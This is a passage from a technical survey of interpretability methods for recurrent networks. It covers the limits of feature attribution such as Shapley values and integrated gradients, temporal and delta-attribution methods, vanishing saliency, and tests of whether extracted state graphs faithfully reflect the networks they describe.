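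Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. It covers any method whose scores add up in this way and that scores each input by its own function alone when the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs. If the model could be any member of a rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, a user who sees only these scores can't in general beat random guessing about how the output responds to changes in one input, because very different models can share the same scores. The theorem assumes inputs with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't strictly apply to 0s and 1s, but the failure on 1111 is of the same kind.

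The mistake can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. They recommend choosing a precise question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Their theorem is about the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often a trained network's scores are misleading.

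### When an effect began and how long it lasted

A single attribution score per item cannot show when the item's effect began, how long it lasted or what it depended on. Suppose one word immediately raises a sentiment network's intermediate prediction by 0.3, and the rise lasts until the end of the review. Another word has no visible effect for ten steps, until a later word triggers a rise of 0.3. Occlusion gives both words a score of 0.3. A third word might change the prediction for half the review before something cancels the change, and it would score zero.

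An obvious reply is to compute the scores again after every step. For 1111 the Shapley values are:

| After step | Network's report | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (odd) | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0 (even) | 0 | 0 | | |
| 3 | 1 (odd) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| 4 | 0 (even) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to the intermediate predictions, so the series shows when the report changed, but not why. At step 2, another 1 arrived and turned the report from odd to even, yet that 1 scores zero and only item 1's score changed.

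Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, make such changes the thing to be explained. They give the example of a patient whose predicted risk of sepsis goes from 10% to 90% and then down to 70%. A doctor wants to know what caused the recovery, but ordinary scores at the last step still highlight whatever made the risk high. For methods like Shapley values with a fixed baseline, they prove that the change between two predictions splits exactly into three parts:

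change = scores of the new items + changes in the scores of items present both times − old scores of items that have dropped out

The last part disappears for a network that reads everything from the start. At step 2 of the table, the new item contributes 0 and the older item, a 1, contributes 0 − 1 = −1, so the formula assigns the whole change to the older item as a "delayed effect". The arithmetic is right, but anyone who concluded that the older item caused the change would be misled.

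Kim and colleagues' method, SWING, is a form of integrated gradients that starts from the patient's recent data instead of a row of zeros. They tested it mainly on LSTMs that monitor intensive-care patients. Removing the 50 data points it ranked highest moved the predictions by 23.87 on their scale, compared with 13.42 for ordinary integrated gradients. Results of such tests depend heavily on what replaces the removed data. With the same attribution scores on the same network, filling the gaps with zeros moved the predictions by 28.12, while repeating the last real value moved them by 12.98. More than half of the larger figure may therefore come from feeding the network unrealistic data. *DeltaSHAP* similarly applies Shapley values to changes between predictions. Computing a new explanation at every step also takes a lot of computation, so *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026), designed for monitoring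 data centres, computes a new SWING explanation only at selected moments.

A fuller record would score every earlier item for every later prediction. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, define such a score in their method WinIT. The importance of a measurement at time a for the prediction at time b is

I(a, b) = i(a…b) − i(a+1…b)

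where i(a…b) is how far the prediction at b moves if the measurement is unknown from a to b. They subtract because successive readings, of blood pressure for example, carry much the same information, so hiding only one of them would change little. A separate network fills in plausible values for the hidden readings.

The scores I(a, b) show delays and durations, but Leung and colleagues average them over a window of later predictions when comparing WinIT with other methods. With a window of ten, an effect of 1 on a single prediction gets the same score as an effect of 0.1 on all ten. Even so, WinIT handles delays much better than methods that look only at the current step. The researchers trained GRUs on artificial data in which the important readings were known. In one task a spike in the data changes the correct answer immediately, in another it does so after a delay, and in the third,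 which reading matters depends on a hidden state of the process that produced the data. A method scores 1 in this evaluation if it ranks the important readings above all others.

| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| FIT (effect on the same step only) | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask (learns which readings to keep) | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
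| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

WinIT almost solves the delayed task, so an attribution method can handle a delay if it is designed to. No method came close to solving the state task.

Keeping the full set of scores can produce too many numbers to interpret. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) used patient records with 2,016 steps and 231 measurements. Scoring every reading for every prediction gives about 939 million numbers per patient for a single outcome, roughly half of them for readings that came after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian found no clear way to combine these into something a doctor could use. In the two patients they examined, gradient-based maps taken five minutes apart differed sharply and put nearly all the weight on the current step. Their model was a type of transformer, so recurrence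 isn't the only possible cause of that bias.

### One task, two mechanisms

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, tested attribution on LSTMs after setting every weight by hand so that each network carried out a known procedure. Two of the networks decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains an a before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c. Other letters may come in between, so "acb" counts, and a good heatmap of it should mark the a and the b and leave the c blank.

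One network keeps seven counters in its cell state. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's read so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that have completed a pair. After "aaabbc" the counters are at 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. The network outputs "yes" if any of the last three is above zero. The other network simulates a finite automaton. It has one hidden unit for each combination of state and latest letter, and its forget gate clears the cell at every step. Both networks solve the task perfectly.

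Hao applied five attribution methods: occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and "saliency" (here, the plain derivative summed over an item's entries). On the counter network, all but saliency gave positive scores only to letters in a valid pair. LRP left out the first letter of each pair because it follows the counters that feed the answer, and the a in "acb" doesn't increase any of those. Occlusion marked both letters of the pair in "acb", but it scored both a's zero in "aacb", since removing either leaves the other to complete the pair.

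Attribution was much harder on the automaton network. Saliency, gradient times input and LRP marked only the last letter of the string. Earlier letters can affect the answer only through the previous hidden state. The methods probably missed them because that route runs through gates that are fully open or shut, where derivatives are close to zero and LRP passes back no relevance. Occlusion failed because replacing a letter with zeros sets the hidden state to zero, which this network treats as its starting state, so occluding a letter also erases everything before it. In "aacb", occlusion therefore marks the irrelevant c and misses the first a.

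Hao then tested the scores on 100 random strings with the answer "yes". A program removed the highest-scoring letter from each string, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no valid pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string that the program removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
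| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients is nearly as good as possible on one network and nearly random on the other, though the two give the same answer to every string. In theory, it should give the same scores to networks that compute the same function. But these two agree only on whole letters, and integrated gradients also runs them on fractions of letters, where they can differ. This fault is in the computation, and a method that only deleted whole letters and used the yes-or-no answer would avoid it. But, as with the two odd-or-even networks, its scores would still lack the information to show that one network counts and the other moves between states.

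Attribution results for two other hand-built networks depended heavily on saturation, where a unit is so close to its limit that small changes hardly affect it. One network predicted the next closing bracket. Its derivatives were so near zero that all three gradient-based methods produced blank maps, although LRP marked the matching bracket. The other network compared the number of a's and b's, and LRP gave no score to any opening stretch with equal numbers of each. To test whether saturation was responsible, Hao made the gates slightly less saturated. With the gates at 0.982, only 0.2% of test strings had this blank stretch, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%. With the gates almost at 1, accuracy was 100%, but up to 99.8% of strings had the blank stretch.

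Trained networks may be less saturated than this. Gradient times input and LRP recovered the order of two numbers from the trained subtraction networks described earlier. Hao's results prove that the methods can fail on a network that works perfectly, but they don't show how common such networks are in practice.

### Why early items fade

A weakness of derivative-based scores is that they can become very small for early items in a long sequence. As described earlier, the derivative of the output with respect to item s contains a recurrent Jacobian for every later step. If none of these Jacobians stretches a vector by more than a factor γ, the derivative is no larger than γ^(T−s) times the product of the sizes of the readout matrix W and the input Jacobian J^inp_s. For γ = 0.9, this bound falls to about 4% of that product after 30 steps and 0.06% after 70.

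Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that gates don't prevent this. When the terms that pass through the weight matrices have died out, they reduce each LSTM step to

∂h_t/∂h_{t-1} ≈ o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_t)) ⊙ f_t

This makes the fading look faster than it is. Along the cell state, each step multiplies a change by the forget gate f_t alone, and the other two factors apply only once, when h_T is computed from the last cell state. But their main conclusion holds: how much of an early item's score survives depends on the forget gates.

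If the network no longer stores any information about an early word, the word's derivative should be small and its score low. But the derivative can also be small when the network stores the word perfectly. A more robust odd-or-even network, for example, could halve any error at each step by pulling the hidden state back towards 0 or 1. After twenty more items, the product of the recurrent Jacobians would have shrunk to (1/2)^20, or about one millionth, yet flipping the first item would still flip the answer. The pull that protects the memory from errors also shrinks the derivative, so the method is least reliable where the network's memory of a discrete fact is most secure. A line attractor preserves derivatives better, because changes along it hardly shrink.

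To measure the fading, Ismail and colleagues made artificial sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. They filled them with random noise and added a block of 1s for one class or subtracted it for the other. The block came early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100). They then compared each network's map of derivatives R with the input x, using the overlap

Σ min(|x_i|, R_i) / Σ max(|x_i|, R_i)

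Each cell of the table gives the network's accuracy in per cent, followed by the overlap.

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4 / 0.000 | 98.6 / 0.000 | 100.0 / 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7 / 0.000 | 53.2 / 0.000 | 100.0 / 0.013 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100.0 / 0.048 | 100.0 / 0.048 | 100.0 / 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0 / 0.103 | 100.0 / 0.124 | 100.0 / 0.110 |

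The early block is poor evidence that the LSTM's map fails. The LSTM's accuracy there was 53.4%, close to guessing between two classes, so it had hardly learned to use the block and there was little for any method to attribute to it. The middle block is a fair test. The LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used the block, but the overlap was still zero to three decimal places. A map for one of these sequences showed importance only in the last few steps, after the block had ended.

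The overlap figure is flawed because it compares the sizes of values as well as their locations. A map that marked the right region with tiny values would also score almost zero. Brain scans provide better evidence. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to tell which task a person was doing from a scan that covered the task and then a rest period. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, yet over 70% of the top tenth of features in the LSTM's map came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features chosen from the map of a different network, one with input-cell attention, lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM's own map had missed features that the LSTM relied on.

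### New architectures and new training

Input-cell attention is Ismail and colleagues' remedy. At each step, the LSTM reads a weighted mixture of all the items so far instead of just the current one:

M_t = A_t X_t

where X_t holds the items up to step t and A_t holds weights that a small extra network computes from them. The last step then has a direct connection to every item, and the derivative no longer has to pass through the whole chain. The connections need to exist throughout. When the researchers added them only to the last ten steps, importance reached further back but still faded out.

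In the block experiment, both the maps and the accuracy on early blocks improved. But this remedy replaces the network, so a bank that already runs an LSTM can't use it to explain last month's decisions. The new network also doesn't have to carry as much information in its hidden state, and an analyst may have wanted to understand how the original network carried it.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, keep the architecture and change the training. At each training step, a program masks the features with the smallest derivatives to make an altered input x̃. The training then minimises

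ordinary error + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where KL measures how far the predictions on the two inputs differ. The network learns to make the same prediction without the features that its derivatives mark as unimportant. This doubles the memory needed, and for an image classifier it more than tripled the training time. In a repeat of the block experiment, the LSTM's maps found the block wherever it was, with no bias towards late steps.

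A broader test in the same paper was less favourable. It used ten artificial datasets and compared each map with a random ranking of the features. Precision is the share of highlighted features that are important, and recall is the share of important features that the map highlights. The table shows the difference from the random ranking, so a negative number means worse than chance.

| Network and method | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, guided training | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, guided training |
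|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, derivative | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention, derivative | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention, integrated gradients | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 |

Guided training helped the plain LSTM find more of the important features, but its precision stayed below random with all six methods tested. Input-cell attention helped more, and combining the two worked best.

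Fading is a problem only for attribution methods that use derivatives. Occlusion and TimeSHAP rerun the network on altered sequences, so they can detect an early item's influence even if the derivative with respect to that item is very small. But Shapley values still give zeros on the sequence 1111, because they average exact effects of opposite sign, which cancel out.

### Averages over a dataset

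Wang, Wang and Ma (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs*, argue that explaining single cases can miss what a network has learned overall. Averaging heatmaps across many cases can show which features the network relies on most. The fraud analysts who averaged TimeSHAP scores, for example, noticed how heavily the network weighted clients' ages.

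Average attribution scores are much less reliable for behaviour that depends on the hidden state. For example, the scores of every 1 can be averaged across all sixteen sequences of four 0s and 1s. The average Shapley value is +0.25, which suggests that a 1 pushes the odd-or-even network towards "odd". The average occlusion score is 0, which suggests that a 1 has no effect. Ignoring the signs raises the average occlusion score to 1, which suggests that a 1 has the largest possible effect but gives no direction. All three averages are correct, but none of them reveals that each 1 switches the network between "odd" and "even".

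To recover the rule, the analyst has to group the 1s by the network's hidden state when it read them. The effect on the hidden state is then +1 in one group and −1 in the other, which are the two arrows of the state graph. The barcodes described earlier separate effects in a similar way, by comparing a word's effect when the hidden state is on the line attractor with its effect when the state is off it. Arras and colleagues did this for film reviews without examining hidden states, by averaging only over phrases in which a negation came before a sentiment word, but they had to know in advance which pattern to look for.

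ViSFA, the tool that Wang, Wang and Ma built, can partly show what happens across a sequence. It works with LSTMs that have attention weights, numbers the network learns for the importance of each event, and lets the user keep only the events whose weights fall within a chosen range. It then groups similar sequences within each predicted class and shows how the values of important features change over time in each group. This can reveal several typical patterns that a single average would hide. However, the groups consist of similar inputs, and two similar medical histories can leave a network in different hidden states if they differ in one decisive event.

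### Scores taken from the hidden states

Attribution doesn't have to start from the output. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, derive scores for input words from the way a language model's hidden states change as it reads. Their models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier word and don't have a recurrent update. The method therefore approximates one. It collects the vectors h_t that one layer produces for successive tokens, subtracts the part due to the prompt's instructions, and finds the matrix A that best fits

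h_{t+1} ≈ A h_t

The eigenvectors of A, called modes, are directions in which the hidden states grow, shrink or oscillate as the text goes on. A variant predicts each state from several earlier ones. The method keeps the five strongest modes φ_1 to φ_5 and gives token t the score

s_t = Σ_i |⟨h_t − h_{t-1}, φ_i⟩| / ‖φ_i‖

which measures how far the token moved the hidden state along those modes.

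Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with three to seven billion parameters to classify sentiment, hate speech and fake news, and tested the attribution scores on 1,000 sentences for each task. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, rank the important words and treated its rankings as the correct answer. For negative reviews on the Llama model, DMDIntel's top 20 words included 68% of the words GPT-4.1 had chosen, compared with 60% for integrated gradients and 47% for a version of SHAP. On fake news the figure was 76%, against 60% and 48% for its top ten.

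These results show agreement with GPT-4.1 about which words ought to matter, but the model under study may have used other words. The model's dynamics may also contribute little to the results. Replacing the modes with ordinary principal components, which do not depend on the order of the hidden states, gave 66% on the negative reviews and 70% on fake news.

A second test masked the highest-scoring words and measured the effect on the model. Joshi and colleagues report that DMDIntel consistently came first or second, but by their accuracy figures it came last in four of nine comparisons with integrated gradients and principal components. Masking its words caused the largest drop in accuracy in two comparisons and the second largest in three. On hate speech with the Qwen model, accuracy fell by 57.0% with integrated gradients and 44.3% with DMDIntel.

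The formula helps to explain the gap. It doesn't include the output, so a word gets the same score whichever class the analyst asks about, and a word can move the hidden state a long way without affecting the prediction. Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the movement. Although DMDIntel analyses a whole trajectory, it produces one number per word, as the other methods do.

A local explanation can keep the order of events if it doesn't score the input. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) explains what a game-playing program will do next from its current position. The method groups the positions reachable within a fixed number of moves by how likely the program is to go from one to another, then picks out those that many routes pass through. In a maze of four rooms, the groups roughly matched the rooms and the selected positions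 were the doors. A series of moves can then be explained as heading for a particular door, without crediting any single observation. However, the method groups positions in the game rather than a network's hidden states.

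## Whether a state graph is faithful to the network

A state graph shows the steps that a heatmap leaves out, but only if the network takes those steps. The usual evidence that it does is a high rate of agreement between the graph's predictions and the network's. Wang and colleagues measured this rate on test data for their 40-state graphs. The predictions matched on 99.88% of toxic comments, 97.04% of Quora questions, classified as sincere or insincere, and 85.59% of news articles, classified by four topics. Wang and colleagues concluded that the graphs represent the networks faithfully.

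### What the agreement rate measures

Agreement is the share of inputs on which the graph and the network give the same final label. High agreement is easier to reach when one label dominates. The toxic-comment network was right on 95% of its training comments, and 92% of those comments were positive, so it must have labelled at least 87% of them positive. A graph with a single node marked "positive" would therefore have agreed with it at least 87% of the time. On the news articles, which are a harder test, the graph disagreed with the network on 14.4% of test articles, while the network was wrong on only 12.3%, so a developer using the graph to study the network's mistakes would encounter more disagreements than mistakes.

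The rate also gives very little information about the arrows. Wang and colleagues' published algorithm returns a PCA and a clustering, but no rule for moving from one node to the next. To get the graph's prediction, one presumably has to run the network, find the node that contains its last hidden state and take that node's usual label. The rate would then measure how well the nodes match the readout. A graph that explains nothing could score 100% if it had one node per class, containing the hidden states that the readout assigns to that class.

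Dong and colleagues say that their probabilistic automaton takes the network's sequence of clusters as input, not the words, because they want it for interpretation, not prediction. The high agreement they report therefore doesn't show that the automaton could classify a review by itself. They also ran L*, whose automata take the actual input. Within the 400-second time limit, L* reached 90% to 100% on artificial languages but returned nothing for either set of film reviews, the smaller of which had a vocabulary of 20,995 words.

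A faithful graph has to reproduce the network's errors, so it can agree closely with the network and still be inaccurate. One of the artificial languages allows a string if the difference between its numbers of 0s and 1s is a multiple of three. An LSTM trained on this language was right on only 64% of test strings, and the L* automaton agreed with that LSTM on 90%.

Wang and colleagues also cite a figure of 97% from earlier work as agreement between abstract states and a network, but it is the accuracy of a separate classifier. In *RNNRepair*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM to recognise handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time and clustered its hidden states. They gave each cluster a confidence score for each digit, equal to the share of the cluster's hidden states that the readout assigns to that digit. Then they trained a new linear classifier on the sequence of scores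 for each image. It classified 97.34% of test images correctly, against 98.45% for the LSTM, but the two could disagree on more images than the gap of one point suggests.

On toxic comments, the same procedure gave 88.90%, compared with 92.08% for the network. When the classifier received only the names of the clusters, its accuracy was 80.01% on digits and 63.00% on comments. Each cluster has its own confidence scores, so its name should hold much the same information as the scores. Accuracy probably dropped because arbitrary labels are hard to learn from. Either way, the result depends on the classifier as well as the clusters.

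### A graph that is nearly always right

Suppose a network reads a string of a's and b's and must output "yes" if it contains more a's than b's. Its hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, goes up by 1 for each a, and goes down by 1 for each b. The readout gives "yes" whenever this number is above zero.

Now take a graph with seven nodes, numbered from −3 to 3. An a leads one node up and a b leads one node down, except that an a at node 3 and a b at node −3 change nothing. This graph gives the right answer on every string of up to six letters. At length seven it is right on 127 of the 128 strings. The exception is aaaabbb:

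| Step | Letter | Network's count | Node that contains this count | Node the graph reaches by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | a | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | b | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | b | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network ends at 1 and outputs "yes", but the graph ends at 0 and outputs "no" because node 3 does not record the fourth a.

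Failures become more common with length, from 2 of the 256 strings with eight letters to 11 of the 512 with nine and 22 of the 1,024 with ten. The agreement rate over all 2,047 strings of up to ten letters, including the empty one, is still 98.2%, as good as the figures for real networks. But the graph's position depends mostly on recent letters, while the network's answer depends on all of them, so agreement falls towards 50% on very long random strings. It is also easy to construct strings on which the graph fails, such as a thousand a's followed by three b's, which take it to 0.

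A graph with more nodes still fails, but only on longer strings. A graph that runs from −m to m has 2m + 1 nodes and first fails at length 2m + 1, on m + 1 a's followed by m b's. With 41 nodes, about as many as Wang and colleagues use, it is correct on every string of up to 40 letters. At length 41 it fails on one string in about 2.2 trillion, so a random test will almost certainly miss it.

No finite graph is exact for this task. A string of i a's and a longer string of j a's must lead to different nodes, because adding i b's to each gives strings with different correct answers. The first then has equal numbers of a's and b's, so the answer is "no", while the second still has more a's, so the answer is "yes". This holds for every pair of different lengths, so the graph needs infinitely many nodes.

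Recurrent networks do learn tasks of this type. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learned to predict languages no finite automaton can process. (A network on a real computer stores its numbers with finite precision, so strictly speaking it has finitely many states, but far too many to draw.)

The fourth column of the table matters more for real tools than the fifth. If we run the network and look up the node that contains its last count, we get the right answer for strings of any length, because no node mixes positive counts with zero or negative ones. This graph would therefore score 100% by the measure that Wang and colleagues seem to use. It fails only when we follow its arrows from node to node instead of running the network.

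### Kolen's objection

John Kolen raised a more basic doubt early in this research. In *Fool's Gold*, he argued that the person who divides up the hidden states may be creating the machine that the method appears to find.

In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups hidden states that are close together now, but in some systems close states soon separate. One of Kolen's examples doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. An observer writes A when the number is in the lowest third of the range from 0 to 1, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Starting from 0.30, the observer writes A, B, A, B, C, B. Starting from 0.31, the observer writes A, B, A, B, C, C. A graph of this system would need several arrows out of the same node, so it would look random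 even though every step follows a fixed rule. Smaller nodes don't solve this, because the gap between two nearby numbers keeps doubling until it is wider than a node.

Kolen showed the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three units. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step some of the points gave one output and some the other, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network moves in.

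The other part of the argument uses a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes l if the dot is left of a dividing line and r if it is right. The record consists of runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. The records from wheels of all speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the automaton would have to remember how long each run of r's was. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce matching runs of three letters, and this language belongs to a still more complex class. Kolen blames "the researcher's bias" for the kind of machine the observer finds.

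I think the wheel is the weaker half, though the reply needs some care.

The dot receives no input, and its only outputs are the letters the observer chooses to write. A classifier's inputs and labels come from its task, and any function from inputs to labels has only one smallest automaton, if a finite one exists. Kolen's change of class also depends on pooling wheels that turn at many different speeds, whereas a trained network has one set of weights.

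The doubling example is harder to dismiss, but trained networks often do the opposite. In the maze-running networks described earlier, the gap between two nearly identical copies shrank during a run and grew only in untrained networks. Casey's theorem supports the same conclusion for networks that robustly carry out a finite automaton's computation. Kolen conceded that an engineer who wants only the automaton, and will throw the network away afterwards, needn't care whether the two work alike. But anyone who wants to explain the network has to check that hidden states in one node have the same future.

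### Clusters and true states

For artificial languages, researchers can make this check directly. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained networks on 59 languages whose smallest automata they knew, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network alongside its automaton, so that every hidden state came with a true automaton state. (For LSTMs they clustered the cell state together with the hidden state.) Then they measured the ambiguity of each cluster,

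−Σ_q p_q log p_q

where p_q is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. Ambiguity is 0 if the whole cluster belongs to one state and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. On the odd-or-even task, a cluster with 90 hidden states from EVEN and 10 from ODD would have an ambiguity of 0.47.

A linear classifier given the true states could separate them perfectly in 91% of the networks. Without them, k-means produced perfect clusters in 58%, and only when allowed eight times as many clusters as automaton states. Its average ambiguity was low, at 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. So the hidden states usually contain the distinctions between automaton states, but clustering often misses some of them. Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on clusters alone in safety-critical uses such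 as self-driving cars.

Another clustering method was perfect in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it produced as many as about 1,500 clusters from some 2,500 hidden states. Clusters that small are almost certain to be pure, and a graph with that many of them is impossible to read.

Perfect clusters could produce automata with redundant states, but merging those states gave the correct automaton. GRUs had the clearest clusters of the four network types, which is encouraging for Wang and colleagues, who used GRUs. But the figure of "eight times the number of automaton states" can't be applied to a film-review network, because nobody knows that number or whether it is finite.

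Toolmakers therefore choose the number of clusters by some other rule. Xie and colleagues start from one cluster and add more until, on average, the readout gives the same label to a large enough majority of each cluster's hidden states. This rule is reasonable, but it depends only on the label the network would give now. In the counting example, it gives no reason to separate a count of 3 from a count of 4, because both get the label "yes", even though the correct answers differ after three more b's. Adding clusters doesn't always add detail, either. In one experiment on balanced parentheses by Dong and colleagues, the automaton had fewer states with ten clusters than with six, because their algorithm also merges states after clustering.

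### Machines that are too small

Merging states can make a graph misleading even when every output stays correct. Danesh and colleagues compared their state graphs of Atari players with the minimised versions that an earlier method produced. The clearest case was the game Boxing, where one version of the full graph had 1,274 states and no decision points, so the player made a fixed series of moves whatever appeared on the screen. Minimisation reduced this graph to 19 states, all of them decision points. Both versions scored the maximum of 100.

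The large graph, with 1,274 states, shows that the player doesn't use the screen at every step. A machine with that many states can track its place in a long series of moves by its state alone. The small graph has only 19 states, too few to do this, so it has to rely on the screen. Anyone who read only the small graph would wrongly conclude that the player uses the screen at every step.

Paull and Unger's 1959 minimisation algorithm is meant for machines whose behaviour is only partly specified. It can merge two states as long as no recorded observation leads to a conflict between them. In these games most states had only one recorded observation, so many could be merged. In the simulated moon landing, the minimised machine played worse than the full machine, scoring 147 rather than 204.9. The landings vary at random, so the minimised machine probably met situations where it needed to distinguish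 states that had been merged because the recordings showed no conflict between them.

Danesh and colleagues prefer reductions that leave every move unchanged. Besides collapsing unbranched chains, they unroll loops that the machine goes round only once per visit, combine parallel arrows between two nodes, and replace the warm-up period of a game with a single arrow. The reduced graph keeps only the points where the screen affects what the machine does next.

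The pruning test described earlier goes further and removes any branch that the machine can do without. The paper compares an unnecessary branch to a driver's choosing between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even or an odd number. The temperature affects the route, but the driver would arrive just as well without checking it.

The unpruned graph is therefore the better account of what the player does, since a pruned graph describes what would be enough to win. Neither is quite a graph of the original network, because the researchers may retrain the network if rounding off its hidden states lowers the score.

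### Harder tests

An agreement rate on final labels is easy to compute, but several other tests would be more informative. One checks at each step whether the graph's arrow for the next item leads from the node of the network's current hidden state to the node of its next hidden state. On aaaabbb, the seven-node graph passes this test at six steps and fails at the fifth, where the count goes from 4 to 3 and the graph moves from node 3 to node 2. The same graph scores 100% on labels looked up from the last hidden state, so that score misses the fault.

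Small error rates add up when the graph runs by itself. If its arrows are right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel, it will match the network through a whole 40-word review about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰).

Length should be tested separately, because an ordinary test set contains sequences about as long as those in the training set. Muškardin and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Zeng and Smyth that clusters became unstable on longer sequences. On the languages they tested themselves, however, the clusters' ambiguity stayed constant on sequences of 100 to 200 symbols, provided the network remained accurate at that length.

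It also helps to search for disagreements deliberately instead of relying on random strings. Weiss and colleagues added such a search to L*, and it can find errors that thousands of test strings miss. Slimi and colleagues count two kinds of disagreement separately: inputs that only the graph accepts and inputs that only the network accepts. They found 100% agreement on the seven Tomita grammars. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) also obtained faithful automata for all seven, so the case for state graphs is very strong on languages like these.

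The most demanding test replaces the network's hidden state partway through a review with one recorded in a different node, then lets the network read the remaining words. If the graph is right, the rest of the state trace and the final label should follow the new node. A swap within one node should make no difference. In the counting network, a count of 3 and a count of 5 both belong to node 3, but swapping one for the other before the network reads bbb changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so the node has merged states that lead to different answers.

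### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Such interventions matter because a hidden state can contain information that has little effect on the output. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamical Parameters* on nine pretrained, general-purpose time-series forecasters. These are not recurrent classifiers, but the question is the same. They generated pairs of histories with identical random noise that differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend. They then tested whether a simple linear method could read the property from the hidden state, and whether the forecast changed as it should when the property changed.

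In 42 of the 63 combinations of model and property, the reading from the hidden state reached more than 95% of a reference that had extra information about how the data arose. The forecasts did much worse, with a median response of 0.46 on a scale where 1 is the expected response and 0 is none. Of the 42 combinations above 95%, 20 had a response below 0.5, and five responded in the wrong direction. For the slope of a trend, eight of the nine models had a nearly perfect reading, but three of those eight moved their forecasts the wrong way.

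Yang and colleagues then calculated what change to the hidden state would produce the right forecast, and made that change directly. This worked in all 63 cases. The altered histories had changed the hidden state in almost unrelated directions, and 99.6% of the squared length of those changes lay in directions where small changes don't affect the forecast.

A state graph can have the same problem. Two clusters may differ in an easily named feature, such as whether the review has mentioned the price, that the readout and all later steps don't use. The node labels would then be accurate, but the graph would wrongly suggest that the feature affects what the network does. Clustering by distance makes this more likely because the distance depends on every direction of the hidden state, including those the network doesn't use.

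Successful edits need controls as well. Yang and colleagues found that the effective edits shared a small set of directions, but when they shuffled the target forecasts between inputs, the edits usually shared an equally small set. They also warn that an edit can work even if the model doesn't naturally use that direction. For a state graph, a fair control would be to move the hidden state the same distance in a random direction, or to a different point in the same node.

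### Larger models

For newer recurrent designs, it is easy to go from a graph to a network. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives a recipe for writing any finite automaton exactly into a state-space model, the family that includes Mamba. Each automaton state gets its own entry in the hidden state, and each input symbol gets a matrix that moves a 1 from the old state's entry to the new one's. On the odd-or-even task, EVEN is (1, 0) and ODD is (0, 1). Reading a 0 multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that leaves it alone, and reading a 1 multiplies it by

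A(1) = [0 1; 1 0]

which swaps the two entries. The graph is exact, and its size equals the length of the hidden state. Attempts to go the other way, from a trained state-space model to a graph, seem to be rare.

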